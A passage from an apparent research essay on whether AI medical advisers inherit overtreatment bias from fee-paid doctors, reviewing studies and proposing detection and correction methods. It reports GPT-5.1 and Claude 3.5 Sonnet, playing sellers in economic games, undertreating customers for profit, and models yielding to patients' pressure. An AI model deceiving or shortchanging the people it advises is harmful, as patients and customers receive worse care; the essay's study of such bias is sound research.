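This caution need not come from fear of lawsuits. A company that cares only about patients' safety would also discourage people from choosing their own antibiotics, as Chen and colleagues accept. Liability also doesn't easily explain why models from the same company differ. GPT-4o recommended drugs without a caution more than half the time, while GPT-5.5 was about as guarded as the hospital's chatbot, though OpenAI presumably faced similar legal risks for both. The company may have become more careful, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers classified phrases. GPT-4o often wrote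 that "the doctor may prescribe" something, which they counted as a recommendation without a caution.

The warnings could also come from training text, without a developer deciding to add them. Leaflets and health websites list the side effects of almost every drug but include much less about the harm from a blood test. A model that learned from them would attach warnings to drugs.

Some of the preference for tests may be good advice. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong, and a chatbot that can't examine anyone has good reason to suggest a test before a drug. But when it mentioned a test, it almost always recommended it without reservation, even though some tests carry risks or lead to needless treatment.

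Liability is therefore a plausible cause of the caution, but the experiment doesn't separate it from concern for safety or habits in the training text. None of these explanations depends on how doctors are paid.

### When the model is the seller

The models in these tests had no financial interest in their advice. Erlei and Meub gave GPT-5.1 one by having it play the sellers in the laboratory game that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran with students. Copies of the model also played the customers. In the instructions, Erlei and Meub called the roles "Player A" and "Player B", explained how each earned points, and told the model to find a strategy and plan ahead.

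In some versions, the instructions also gave the sellers a goal: to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness between seller and customer, or to maximize the total payoff of both. In these versions, four sellers competed over 16 rounds and customers couldn't recognise them. The table shows how often sellers chose the small treatment for customers who needed the large one.

| Seller | Undertreatment, no rules | Undertreatment, verifiable treatment |
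|---|---|---|
| Students in the original experiment | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | Almost 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximize its own payoff | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximize the total payoff | 6% | 3% |

Without instructions to consider the customer, GPT-5.1 cheated more consistently than the students. Adding one sentence about fairness or total payoff to the instructions almost eliminated the undertreatment. When instructed to be fair, GPT-5.1 gave some customers the large treatment when the small one would have worked. This reduced the difference between the two players' earnings, which is probably also why some of the students did it.

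Honesty could lose the seller money. When GPT-5.1 tried to maximize the total payoff, it set prices so low that it lost money on average when there were no rules. A business probably wouldn't let such an adviser keep setting its prices.

This experiment provides little evidence about inherited incentive bias, because the rewards were in the prompt. GPT-5.1 could calculate from the payoffs that the small treatment was more profitable, without having learned from human sellers to favor it. It also undertreated customers rather than overtreating them, because undertreatment paid better under the prices it set.

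In the running example, the model trained on an equal mix of paid and salaried dentists' records recommends the unneeded filling 50% of the time, and 23 percentage points of that are inherited bias. Suppose a dental chain now uses the model and tells it that each filling earns the chain 4 points of profit. If the model gives that profit the same weight as the paid dentists do, its total rises from 0 to 2 and it recommends the filling 88% of the time. Deleting the sentence about profit returns the rate to 50%, which still includes the 23 percentage points of inherited bias.

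*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) comes closer to testing inheritance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the sellers, and people played the customers. In one version, Erlei gave the model 300 records of an earlier market with human sellers. When customers could verify their treatment, the model used these records to set more attractive prices, which drew more customers, but it then undertreated many of them.

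The model's undertreatment must have come from something other than the human records. Each record contained only the prices on offer and the seller the customer chose, so the records could teach the model how to attract customers but didn't show what the human sellers did next. Models without the records also intended to cheat.

Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to the model, and most did. When sellers could also choose the model's goal, the two most popular were maximizing the total payoff and maximizing the seller's own. Customers who could see the goal favoured sellers whose model served both sides, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. These gains disappeared when the goal was hidden. Businesses that deploy AI advisers may therefore have a reason to make them honest, but only if customers can check the adviser's goal.

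### Four explanations for the extra advice

An AI adviser might recommend too much for at least four reasons besides incentives stated in a prompt. Each would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | Effect on tests | Effect on drugs | What else we would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | More | More | Needed items increase as well, and the unneeded share stays about the same |
| Caution | More | Fewer | More visits and referrals, especially where the harm from extra care is hard to see |
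| Exam-style training | More | More, if a long list earns credit | Accurate diagnoses, skipped routine steps and little attention to cost |
| Inherited effects of pay | More if tests earned the sources money | More if drugs earned them money | Differences that follow local fees, past reforms and who pays the bill |

The simplest explanation for why the models recommended more unneeded drugs in the simulated consultations is that they listed about nine times as many drugs as the doctors, and a similar share were unneeded. Chatbots also wrote more in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where their answers to questions about drug treatment had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for physicians. In the larger of the two comparisons with doctors, the first drug on GPT-4o's list was correct 98.8% of the time, so a much shorter list would usually have included a correct drug. But length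 can't explain why models recommended extra care when Gourabathina and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer.

Caution fits those answers, and it is the only one of the four explanations that directly predicts both halves of the Sichuan result. It also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that models gave in to patients' requests for scans more often than to requests for opioids. It is a poor explanation for ERNIE Bot's four drugs per consultation, although a chatbot playing the doctor may have prescribed because the role seemed to call for it. Models are also not cautious in every respect. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergency cases. It advised waiting for an appointment in a case of respiratory failure, which an adviser trying above all to avoid blame would not do.

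Exam-style training rewards a model for naming the right illness and usually doesn't penalize it for ordering unneeded tests. This would explain why ERNIE Bot diagnosed most patients correctly after covering only 14.5% of the questions and examinations on the researchers' checklist. It would also fit the gap between diagnosis and required steps in KlinikeBench.

Spending more can also help a model find the answer. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), physicians and models diagnosed difficult cases by choosing questions and tests, each with a price. Those who spent more tended to diagnose more accurately. The physicians ordered 7.2 tests and spent $2,963 per case on average. But MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates the work of OpenAI's o3, was more accurate than the physicians or the models on their own at any level of spending. Accuracy therefore doesn't require over-testing.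 Exam-style training has more trouble with the warnings about drugs, since exams give no credit for leaving a drug out.

The size of the excess is hardest to explain by inherited effects of pay. Even the earlier high estimate for a general chatbot, 16 points, would account for only about a sixth of GPT-4o's 92.5% rate of unneeded tests. Copying the doctors in the simulated consultations, whatever their reasons for testing, wouldn't produce that rate either. They ordered an unneeded test in about a third of consultations, or 6% in the nationwide sample. A model that sampled from their behaviour would order unneeded tests about as often, and one that always followed the majority would usually order none, unless its training data came from doctors who tested much more.

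Models do follow doctors in other respects. Avnat and colleagues describe the models in their preventive-care study as mainly emulating physicians, and found that the models sometimes neglected lifestyle advice even more than physicians did. Imitation can therefore lead a model to recommend too little care.

On this evidence, pay is unlikely to be the main reason general chatbots recommend so many tests. Caution and exam-style training explain more of the results, and longer lists account for much of the excess drug recommendations. This conclusion doesn't extend to a model trained mainly on the records of paid practices, where the middle estimate of inherited bias was 25 points. None of the evaluations examined such a model.

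Caution can also hide an inherited bias. Suppose a chatbot's training data biased it toward recommending antibiotics, adding 1 to the total in the formula, and its developer's safety training then subtracted 3. The chatbot would seem reluctant to recommend antibiotics, but the inherited bias would begin to show if the developer relaxed the safety training. For tests, caution and pay can both increase recommendations, so both could contribute to an excess.

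## How an inherited bias can be detected

Developers often check an AI adviser by measuring how often it agrees with experts. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, for example, reports that one small model agreed with a hospital's panel of cancer specialists on treatment in 16 of 17 cases, and another in 10. This check can catch mistakes that only the model makes, but not those it shares with the experts.

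Suppose the software company tests its dental model on patients who don't need a filling, and counts an answer as correct if it matches a paid dentist's advice. A model that always recommends the filling scores 73%, while one that always advises waiting, which is right for these patients, scores 27%. Asking more dentists makes the problem worse, because most of them make the same error. If three paid dentists judge each case independently and the majority decides, the "correct" answer is a filling for 82% of the patients. With five dentists, it is 87%.

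Agreement among experts is more informative when their incentives differ. If dentists paid by fee and dentists on salary disagree about a set of patients, and the model usually agrees with those paid by fee, it may have learned the fee's effect on their judgment. None of the five tests below relies on experts' agreement as conclusive evidence.

| What the tester compares | Run on AI advisers? |
|---|---|
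| The model's advice with the right answer, in cases known to need nothing | Yes |
| The model's advice in identical cases that differ only in the insurance, the payer or the type of clinic | Yes, for insurance |
| Over-recommendation of procedures with similar clinical value but different margins | No known example |
| Models that learned from experts on different payment schemes | No known example |
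| Advice with patients' later health | No known example, but researchers have tested doctors this way |

### Cases that need no treatment

The simplest test is to give the model cases where the right advice is to do nothing and count how often it recommends doing something anyway. The Zurich patient's tooth would be a good case. Si and colleagues used a version of this method when they counted the tests and drugs that chatbots recommended beyond those in the guidelines.

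A high rate of unneeded recommendations can come from an incentive bias, but also from caution, a tendency to give long lists, or an honest mistake. The model trained on the pooled dental records recommends the unneeded filling 50% of the time, while salaried dentists recommend it 27% of the time. A tester who sees only the 50% can't tell how much of it is due to incentives.

The wording of the question can also create an excess. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) asked 41 models about 19 mental health cases and had 29 models rate the possible interventions for the same cases. The models mostly recommended what they rated well, but when the question asked for a specific type of intervention, they more often named options they had rated below zero. So if a tester asks which treatment a tooth needs, a model may recommend a filling even though it would have advised waiting if asked an open question.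 Asking both questions would reveal the difference.

The test should also include patients who need treatment, because a model that never recommends treatment would otherwise get a perfect score. Doubtful cases help too, because they can show the level of risk at which someone starts to treat. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) explains how to use this threshold to infer the relative weight someone gives to needless and missed treatments. If a dentist sees only teeth that are certain to get worse and teeth that are certain not to, filling the first group and leaving the second is consistent with a threshold of either 10% or 90%.

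### Changing only who pays

Another test is to give the model the same case twice, changing only the patient's insurance, the payer or the type of clinic. A model with an incentive bias might recommend more unneeded care in the version where a doctor would earn more from it.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested for bias in ten models that anyone can download. The models rated the urgency of 352 children's emergency visits on a five-level scale. The researchers then added one phrase to each case, for example that the child had commercial insurance or had none, and had the models rate it again. The prompt told the models to ignore insurance.

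With Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase about commercial insurance lowered the urgency rating in 18.5% of cases and raised it in 1.4%. The phrase about having no insurance lowered it in 14.5% and raised it in 5.1%. On balance, the model rated insured children as less urgent, the opposite of what we would expect if it had learned to favor profitable patients. But this is weak evidence about overtreatment, because urgency ratings affect who is treated first, not how much treatment they get.

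Three details of the study would be useful in any test of this kind:

- Almost any added phrase can change a model's answer. Stating that the child's language was English changed 19% of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings. A tester should therefore compare the two insurance phrases with each other, not with a case that mentions no insurance.
- Some models are erratic. Aljohani and colleagues ran each model five times on unchanged cases, and dropped one that gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of them.
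- A model that ignores every added phrase would look unbiased. The researchers therefore also added facts that should matter. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency in 86% of cases.

Other studies examine the care that models recommend. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* gave Chinese models 19 clinical cases, varied the patient's insurance, income and other traits, and asked for the next tests and treatments. It ran each version 25 times and collected 45,600 responses. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested three models on dental X-rays. Adding demographic details changed the treatment plan in 2% to 9% of comparisons, depending on the model. The same method would test the running example if the prompt included the dentist's payment scheme instead of demographic details.

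A difference in the care recommended for insured and uninsured patients could also come from doctors' habit of saving poorer patients money. A better test would make the care free for the patient in both cases and change only whether the clinic earns a fee for it.

The test can also miss a large bias. The company's dental records don't mention the dentists' contracts, so a model trained only on those records can't connect a contract with the advice. It would recommend the unneeded filling 50% of the time at either type of clinic, and the test would show no difference, even though 23 of those percentage points come from the fee.

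### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester gives a model one set of cases from fee-paid clinics and another set from salaried clinics. None of the patients needs a filling. The model's true rates are 28% and 20%, and the tester wants to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

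The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, so if the two rates were really equal, the tester would wrongly report a difference only one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.28 and p₂ = 0.20,

n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.16) / 0.0064 ≈ 443.

The tester therefore needs about 440 cases per group, or 880 in all. If the difference were half as large, 28% against 24%, the tester would need about 1,900 per group. Detecting the 46-point difference between paid and salaried dentists in the running example would take about 15 per group.

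These must be different cases. Asking about one tooth 440 times gives a precise rate for that tooth and almost no information about others. If the model always gives its most likely answer, all 440 replies will be the same.

Testing each case in both versions reduces the number of cases needed. Suppose switching the clinic changes 12% of the answers from waiting to filling and 4% from filling to waiting. The net difference is still 8 points, but about 190 cases are enough because each tooth is compared with itself.

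### Comparing procedures with different margins

If experts' pay has influenced a model, the model should over-recommend profitable procedures more than unprofitable ones of similar clinical value. To test this, a researcher could choose several procedures with similar clinical value but different profit margins, write cases that need none of them, and check whether the model recommends the higher-margin ones more often.

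The formula σ(b + λm) predicts how often fee-paid dentists recommend a procedure with margin m. Suppose three procedures each have b = −1 and their margins are 0, 2 and 4. If λ is 0.5, fee-paid dentists recommend them 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. The log-odds of these rates are −1, 0 and +1, which is a slope of 0.5 per point of margin, equal to λ. A model that copied an equal mix of fee-paid and salaried dentists would have a slope about half as steep.

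It is hard to find procedures that are equally valuable to the patient. Fee-setters may pay more for procedures that are harder or treat more serious problems, and a model could favour those for good reasons. The researcher also needs to know each procedure's cost, because a high fee can leave a small margin. And asking a model about six procedures a thousand times each still gives the researcher only six procedures to compare.

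Comparing models' recommendations for one procedure across regions or years with different fees would help detect an inherited bias, since the procedure's value to patients should change less than its fee. The models would need to be trained on data from those different regions or years.

### Training matched models

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on records from fee-paid experts and one on records from salaried experts, and give both the same new cases. In the running example, the copy trained on fee-paid dentists would recommend the unneeded filling 73% of the time, and the copy trained on salaried dentists 27%. If the dentists and patients were otherwise alike, the fee would account for the difference.

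Both copies should learn from the same number of records with the same training settings. If they start from a general chatbot, they share its existing biases, which therefore have little effect on the difference between them. Training involves some chance, so the researcher should repeat it several times for each set of records.

Aljohani and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of comparison is practical. They also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 written cases labeled with nurses' urgency ratings. Added details about the patient changed the original model's ratings 16% of the time and the retrained copy's 5%. The researchers could therefore measure what the extra training had changed, although they didn't vary anyone's pay.

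Salaried and fee-paid clinics may also differ in their patients or dentists. Records from before and after a payment reform avoid much of this problem. Guidelines and record-keeping can change over the same period, though, so the researcher should also train comparison models on records from places the reform didn't affect.

Suppose the rate of unneeded prescriptions falls from 60% to 35% between the two models from reformed hospitals, and from 58% to 50% between the two from other hospitals. If the reformed hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others, the reform accounts for 17 of the 25 points. That figure could understate the total effect of pay if doctors still hold beliefs they formed under the old scheme. The researcher should also test other services, because spending on these rose after the Chinese drug reform.

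Only someone who can train the model and knows how the experts earned their money can run this test, so a hospital that buys a finished chatbot can't.

### Checking decisions against patients' later health

Patients' later outcomes can expose a mistake even if every expert makes it. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) used this approach to study how emergency doctors test for a heart attack, specifically a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart.

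The data cover 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a test in 2.9% of them. Some patients had a stress test, which makes the heart work harder while doctors monitor it. Others had a catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye to look for a blockage. The cardiologist can then insert a stent, a small tube that reopens the artery. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient later received a stent or bypass surgery, and by this measure 14.6% of tests were positive.

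Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on three-quarters of the patients to predict whether a test would be positive. The model used 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of the visit, such as past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. They then applied it to the remaining quarter. They used the predictions only to sort patients into groups, and judged the doctors' decisions by what happened to each group, without assuming that the predictions were right.

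Overuse was straightforward to find because the tested patients had results. Obermeyer reports in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics* that 1.6% of tests were positive in the lowest-risk group and 52% in the highest. Testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life saved in the lowest-risk group, compared with $46,000 in the highest. Using a common limit of $150,000 per year of life, 62% of the tests were in a low-value set that the model could have identified in advance, even though the average for all tests, about $90,000, looks acceptable.

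### Patients the doctors never tested

Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group. The others had no test results, and the doctors may have had good reasons not to test them. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks and read the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the model had neither kind of information.

Relying on the model's predictions would have been a serious mistake. They implied 2,738 positive results among the high-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested, about ten times the 266 that doctors found. When the researchers added electrocardiograms for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all the highest-risk untested ones.

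Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted the deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks confirmed by a blood test among untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients but 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk. If the doctors had correctly judged the patients in that high-risk group to be safe, its rate should have been low.

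The doctors might still have known about the danger but thought the patients too frail to benefit from treatment. To make this less likely, the researchers left out people aged 80 or over, those with serious illnesses such as advanced cancer, and those whose records showed that the doctor already knew of heart damage. They then looked at patients who hadn't had an electrocardiogram. Doctors give this cheap test to almost anyone with a suspected heart problem, however frail, so they seem not to have suspected one in these patients. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3% of these patients had a serious event. Among those without a blood test for heart damage, the rate was 6.6%.

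The last check used chance differences in testing between shifts. Some teams test more than others, and a patient's arrival time determines which team they see. Patients looked much the same across shifts, and on average those who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better. But among the highest-risk patients, the death rate over the next year was 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived during the shifts that tested most than for those who arrived during the shifts that tested least, a reduction of about a third. This supports the claim that doctors were missing people who needed a test, provided the shifts didn't also differ in other care that affects survival.

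The amount of underuse is much less certain than its existence. Depending on the assumptions, the number of tests that doctors should have added ranges from 16% to almost 100% of the number they ordered.

### Telling pay from misjudgment

In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, a doctor orders a test when the patient's risk seems high enough to justify the cost. Being paid for each test lowers the risk at which the doctor orders one. A doctor who judges risk correctly but wants the fee will therefore test too many low-risk patients, but won't miss the high-risk ones. The doctors in the study tested too many low-risk patients and also missed high-risk ones, so money can't be the whole explanation. They also gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. Pay may still have caused some of the overuse, but the study doesn't measure how much.

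The study also shows why experts who do less are not automatically a better standard. On the shifts with the least testing, doctors tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the shifts with the most testing. They also tested a much smaller share of the highest-risk patients, 5.8% compared with 32.3%.

To apply the method to an AI adviser, researchers would ask it about past patients and compare its recommendations with those patients' outcomes. Overuse without underuse would be consistent with an inherited effect of pay, while finding both would suggest that misjudgment also played a part. Caution could also produce overuse alone, so researchers would need one of the other tests to distinguish it from the effect of pay.

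Researchers could test a dental model for inherited bias by following the teeth that it would have filled but the dentist left untreated. If only 3% of them got worse over two years, most of the recommended fillings were probably unnecessary. The dentists may have left untreated the teeth that looked safest, so the evidence would be stronger if some patients had ended up by chance with dentists who drill less.

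### Flagging decisions that differ from the consensus

Outcomes can take years to appear. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) used inverse reinforcement learning to look for poor decisions without relying on outcomes. They studied 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis in a Boston hospital's intensive care units.

The program first inferred which patient conditions the clinicians seemed to be aiming for. It then scored each patient's treatment by how far the clinicians' choices fell short of the best available ones, judged by those aims. In the main analysis, the researchers discarded the worst-scoring half of the records and ran the program again on the rest.

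This method treats a decision as poor if it departs from the consensus. Suppose the program learns from 100 patients who don't need a filling, and paid dentists recommended one to 73 of them. The program infers that filling teeth is the goal and gives the worst scores to the 27 cases in which the dentist correctly advised waiting. If the researchers discard the worst 25 records, the share recommending a filling rises from 73% to 97%. The method works better where most experts are right, as in Zurich.

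Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first model could lead them to discard good data. They found that patients in the flagged records were no more likely than others to die in hospital, though they point out that death is a crude measure of care. The data also didn't identify private insurance, which limits what the study can show about payment.

Later work tries to go beyond consensus. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses outcomes to choose which decisions to learn from, and gives more weight to the few that seem to determine whether a patient goes into shock. This would help less with needless fillings, which rarely lead to a bad outcome. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) distinguishes between kinds of imperfect decision that standard reward learning can't tell apart. It would still need information about pay to identify the effect of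 a fee.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider whether apparent mistakes reflect information missing from the records. Suppose doctors give one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else, but the records leave out blood pressure. A standard program would classify a quarter of the decisions as wrong. Benac and colleagues instead calculate the smallest hidden adjustment for each patient that would make the doctors' choices look sensible. On intensive care data, this raised the share of decisions the program could reproduce from 63% to 89%.

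Their method assumes that the doctors are close to optimal, so it treats any missing information as a good reason for the decision. But that information could also be the doctor's contract. If a company had pay data for some of its dentists, it could check whether the hidden adjustments were larger for those who earned a fee.

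## How an inherited bias can be corrected

A company that finds its model has inherited a bias from experts' incentives can replace the training data, adjust the data for how the experts were paid, or train on something other than advice. Most of these corrections can introduce a new error, usually undertreatment.

### Learning from experts on other contracts

The simplest correction is to train the model on salaried experts. In the running example, this lowers the rate of unneeded fillings from 73% to 27%. It works if the salaried dentists see similar patients, judge teeth equally well and have no targets that recreate the incentive of a fee.

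Capitation pays a dentist a fixed sum per patient, which removes the gain from extra treatment but can lead to undertreatment. Economists have compared it with fee-for-service in the laboratory, using a design from Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, in which participants decide how much care to give patients in different states of health. In a similar experiment by Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues (2013), *Custom-made healthcare*, each participant treated patients under both schemes. Participants gave too much care under fee-for-service and too little under capitation to patients with the same illnesses and preferences.

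In the running example, the fixed sum gives each filling a margin of −5. The table shows what a model would do if it copied dentists on different contracts.

| Training records | Unneeded fillings recommended | Needed fillings recommended | Correct advice if half the patients need a filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per filling | 73% | 98% | 63% |
| Fixed sum per patient | 3% | 38% | 67% |
| Equal mix of the two | 38% | 68% | 65% |
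| Salary | 27% | 88% | 81% |

Mixing records from the two groups doesn't cancel their biases. The model recommends more needless fillings than one trained only on salaried dentists, and it misses more needed fillings than one trained only on fee-earning dentists. A model that always gives the most common answer would do better here. It would correctly advise both patients who need a filling and patients who don't, as long as fee-earning dentists supplied between about 20% and 67% of the records.

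Experts who earn a bonus for good results may be better teachers. In *Physician Performance Pay*, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues found in the laboratory that adding such a bonus reduced overtreatment under fee-for-service and undertreatment under capitation. Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues (2021) found that how much the bonus helped depended on the payment scheme and how ill the patient was. A company therefore can't assume that a bonus has made all of a clinic's records equally reliable.

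### Estimating the effect of pay and subtracting it

If the company knows how much each dentist earned from a filling, it can keep the fee-earning dentists' records and remove the effect of the fee. In log-odds, the fee-earning dentists' rate for the unneeded filling is +1 and the salaried dentists' is −1. The margins are 4 and 0, so

λ = (1 − (−1)) / (4 − 0) = 2/4 = 0.5.

The company then subtracts λm, which is 2, from the fee-earning dentists' scores. The unneeded filling falls from +1 to −1 and the needed one from 4 to 2. These are the original values of b, the benefit to the patient.

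Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone values, so this calculation depends on the assumptions that the two groups of dentists are comparable and that the log-odds rise in proportion to the margin.

A company with records from salaried dentists for every treatment could train on those alone. An estimate of λ is useful for treatments that only fee-earning dentists have recorded. The crown in the earlier example had a score of +2 and a margin of 10. With λ at 0.5, subtracting 0.5 × 10 from the score gives −3, the crown's true value to the patient.

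A change in the fee can reveal λ even if no dentist is on a salary. Suppose a new fee scale cuts the margin on a filling from 4 to 2, and the same dentists' rate of unneeded fillings falls from 73% to 50%. The log-odds fall from 1 to 0, so λ is again 1/2, and extending the line to a margin of zero gives b = −1. This estimate of b is less precise, with a margin of error of about 0.9 from 100 records at each fee, compared with about 0.4 from 100 salaried records. Other changes over the same period could also distort it.

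Singh and colleagues, whose reward model takes the payment contract as an input, note that it needs data from clinicians paid under different contracts. A single organisation that uses the same contract for all its clinicians cannot provide this. Organisations with different contracts also tend to have clinicians of different skill, so Singh and colleagues would compare organisations that have different contracts but some clinicians of similar skill.

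### When the company subtracts too much

The next table shows what happens to the fee-earning dentists' scores if the company assumes the wrong λ. The true value is 0.5.

| Assumed λ | Score of the unneeded filling | Score of the needed filling | How often a copier recommends the needed filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | +1 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 50% |
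| 1.25 | −4 | −1 | 27% |

At λ = 1, the needed filling scores 0, so the model no longer favours care that the patient needs. Above 1, a model that maximises the score never recommends the filling. Any value between 0.25 and 1 still produces correct advice for both patients, so a rough estimate is good enough for clear cases. It is riskier for patients with a small but real need. A filling with b = 0.5 has an uncorrected score of 2.5, and assuming λ = 0.7 lowers it to −0.3, so the model would not recommend it.

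Real estimates of λ are often rough. In Lu's data, the estimate of λm is about 1.5 for insured patients, with a wide margin of error, and about zero for uninsured ones. If a company subtracted 1.5 from every drug's score, the score of an uninsured patient's drug with b = 1 would fall to −0.5, and a maximiser would withhold it.

Subtracting the correct average bias can still cause undertreatment if the fee affects some experts more than others. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 37% of fee-earning dentists ignore the fee and the other 63% recommend a filling to everyone. Together they recommend fillings to 73% of patients who don't need one and 96% of patients who do. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds correctly lowers the first rate to 27%, but it also lowers the second to about 75%, when it should be 88%.

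### When experts choose how they are paid

Experts often choose their payment scheme, which can distort the estimate of λ. Brosig-Koch, Kairies-Schwarz and Kokot (2017), in *Sorting into payment schemes and medical treatment*, let participants in a laboratory experiment choose between fee-for-service and capitation, and most chose fee-for-service. These participants moved further from the patient's interest after they were given the choice, while those who chose capitation had already kept closer to it beforehand.

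Suppose dentists who choose fees have λ = 0.7, those who choose capitation have λ = 0.3, and the margins are +4 under fees and −4 under capitation. Pay then raises the first group's scores by 2.8 and lowers the second group's by 1.2. These effects differ by 4 points and the margins differ by 8, so the company estimates that λ is 4/8 = 0.5 for everyone.

It then subtracts 2 from the fee-earning dentists' scores, which leaves a bias of 0.8, and adds 2 to the scores of the dentists on capitation, which overshoots by 0.8. Both sets of corrected records favour treatment too much, and a model that copies them recommends the unneeded filling 45% of the time instead of 27%.

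Comparing the same expert's decisions under two payment schemes avoids this problem. Keser and colleagues did this in the laboratory, and a company could do it at a clinic whose patients have different kinds of insurance. It would still have to check that the patients were equally ill.

### Training on results instead of advice

A model can also learn from what happened to patients, to try to find the option with the best result. This could correct the bias that comes from experts' mistaken beliefs and fear of blame, as well as from how they are paid. But the company has to count the cost and harm of treatment as part of the result, because otherwise a needless filling looks like a success.

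It also has to compare similar patients. Suppose 40% of the teeth that need a filling will ache if left unfilled, compared with 5% of the teeth that don't need one. After a filling, 5% of either kind ache. Salaried dentists see 100 patients with each kind of tooth and fill 88 of the teeth that need it and 27 of the others. About 10% of the unfilled teeth later ache, compared with 5% of the filled ones.

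If the records don't show which teeth needed filling, a model would estimate that a filling prevents 5 toothaches per 100 patients. The true figure is 35 for patients who need one and zero for those who don't, or 17.5 on average. The model underestimates the benefit because the dentists left most of the teeth that didn't need filling untreated.

Statistical methods can give more weight to some patients so that the treated and untreated groups look alike. Singh and colleagues consider such methods essential, but the methods can adjust only for recorded differences. Records usually include hospital admissions and deaths but often omit slow decline and symptoms at home. Patients who change insurers may drop out of the data.

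### Giving more weight to critical decisions

The weighting method in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, called CCHAL, learns from the treatment of hospital patients at risk of septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. It works in four steps:

1. A program ranks each patient's treatment by how well it seems to have prevented shock, and divides the credit among the individual decisions.
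2. For each decision, it finds similar moments in the records of patients who avoided shock and of patients who didn't. If clinicians acted differently in the two groups, it marks the decision as critical.
3. It multiplies the credit by this measure of importance, and uses the result as a weight when the model learns from the successful cases.
4. It fits a reward that scores the successful cases above the failures.

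The dissertation compares CCHAL with seven other methods on data from three hospital sources. One measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. CCHAL scored 0.861 on Mayo Clinic data, against 0.838 for the best earlier method, and 0.675 against 0.668 on Christiana Care data. The two were level on a public intensive care dataset. These scores measure how well a model predicts what clinicians did, so a model could score well while copying needless treatment.

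The dissertation suggests that CCHAL might also reduce overtreatment, because it gives little weight to routine moments when good and bad cases received the same care. The dissertation didn't test this because the data had no labels for unnecessary treatment.

Giving records less weight may not correct the bias. Suppose fee-earning dentists recommend an unneeded filling 73% of the time, whether or not the patient later does well, and the method cuts the weight of all these records to a tenth. The training penalty also shrinks to a tenth, but it is still lowest when the model recommends the filling 73% of the time. The weighting helps only if needless treatment leads to visibly worse results, or if the model is too simple to fit the routine cases separately. Needless treatment may have visible effects in sepsis, since the dissertation cites a study by Rhee and colleagues that links unnecessarily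 broad antibiotics to a 22% increase in deaths.

### Guidelines and written criteria

A company can replace raters' personal judgment with a guideline, such as the Swiss one that advised against the Zurich filling, or with a list of grading criteria.

The criteria have to penalise unneeded care. Suppose a grader gives one point for each drug the patient needs and deducts d points for each one the patient doesn't. A model that maximises its expected score will list any drug whose chance of being needed is above d / (1 + d). If d is 0, it lists everything that might help. If d is 1, it lists drugs that are more likely than not to be needed, and if d is 4, only those with a chance above 80%. Too large a deduction causes undertreatment, as an excessive λ does.

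Guidelines can contain an incentive bias of their own. Specialists who write a guideline may earn money from the treatment it covers, or work for the company that makes it. If they set the threshold for treatment too low, every rater who follows the guideline will repeat the error, and their agreement will make the ratings look reliable. The research that panels rely on may also have undisclosed sponsors. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites a survey by Krimsky and Rothenberg in which scientific articles disclosed fewer than 1% of conflicts of interest. A company training a model could reduce this risk by using panels whose members earn nothing from the treatment, though such members may also know less about it.

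Even with a guideline in its instructions, a model may give in to a patient's pressure, as many did in Peng and colleagues' tests.

### Changing what raters earn

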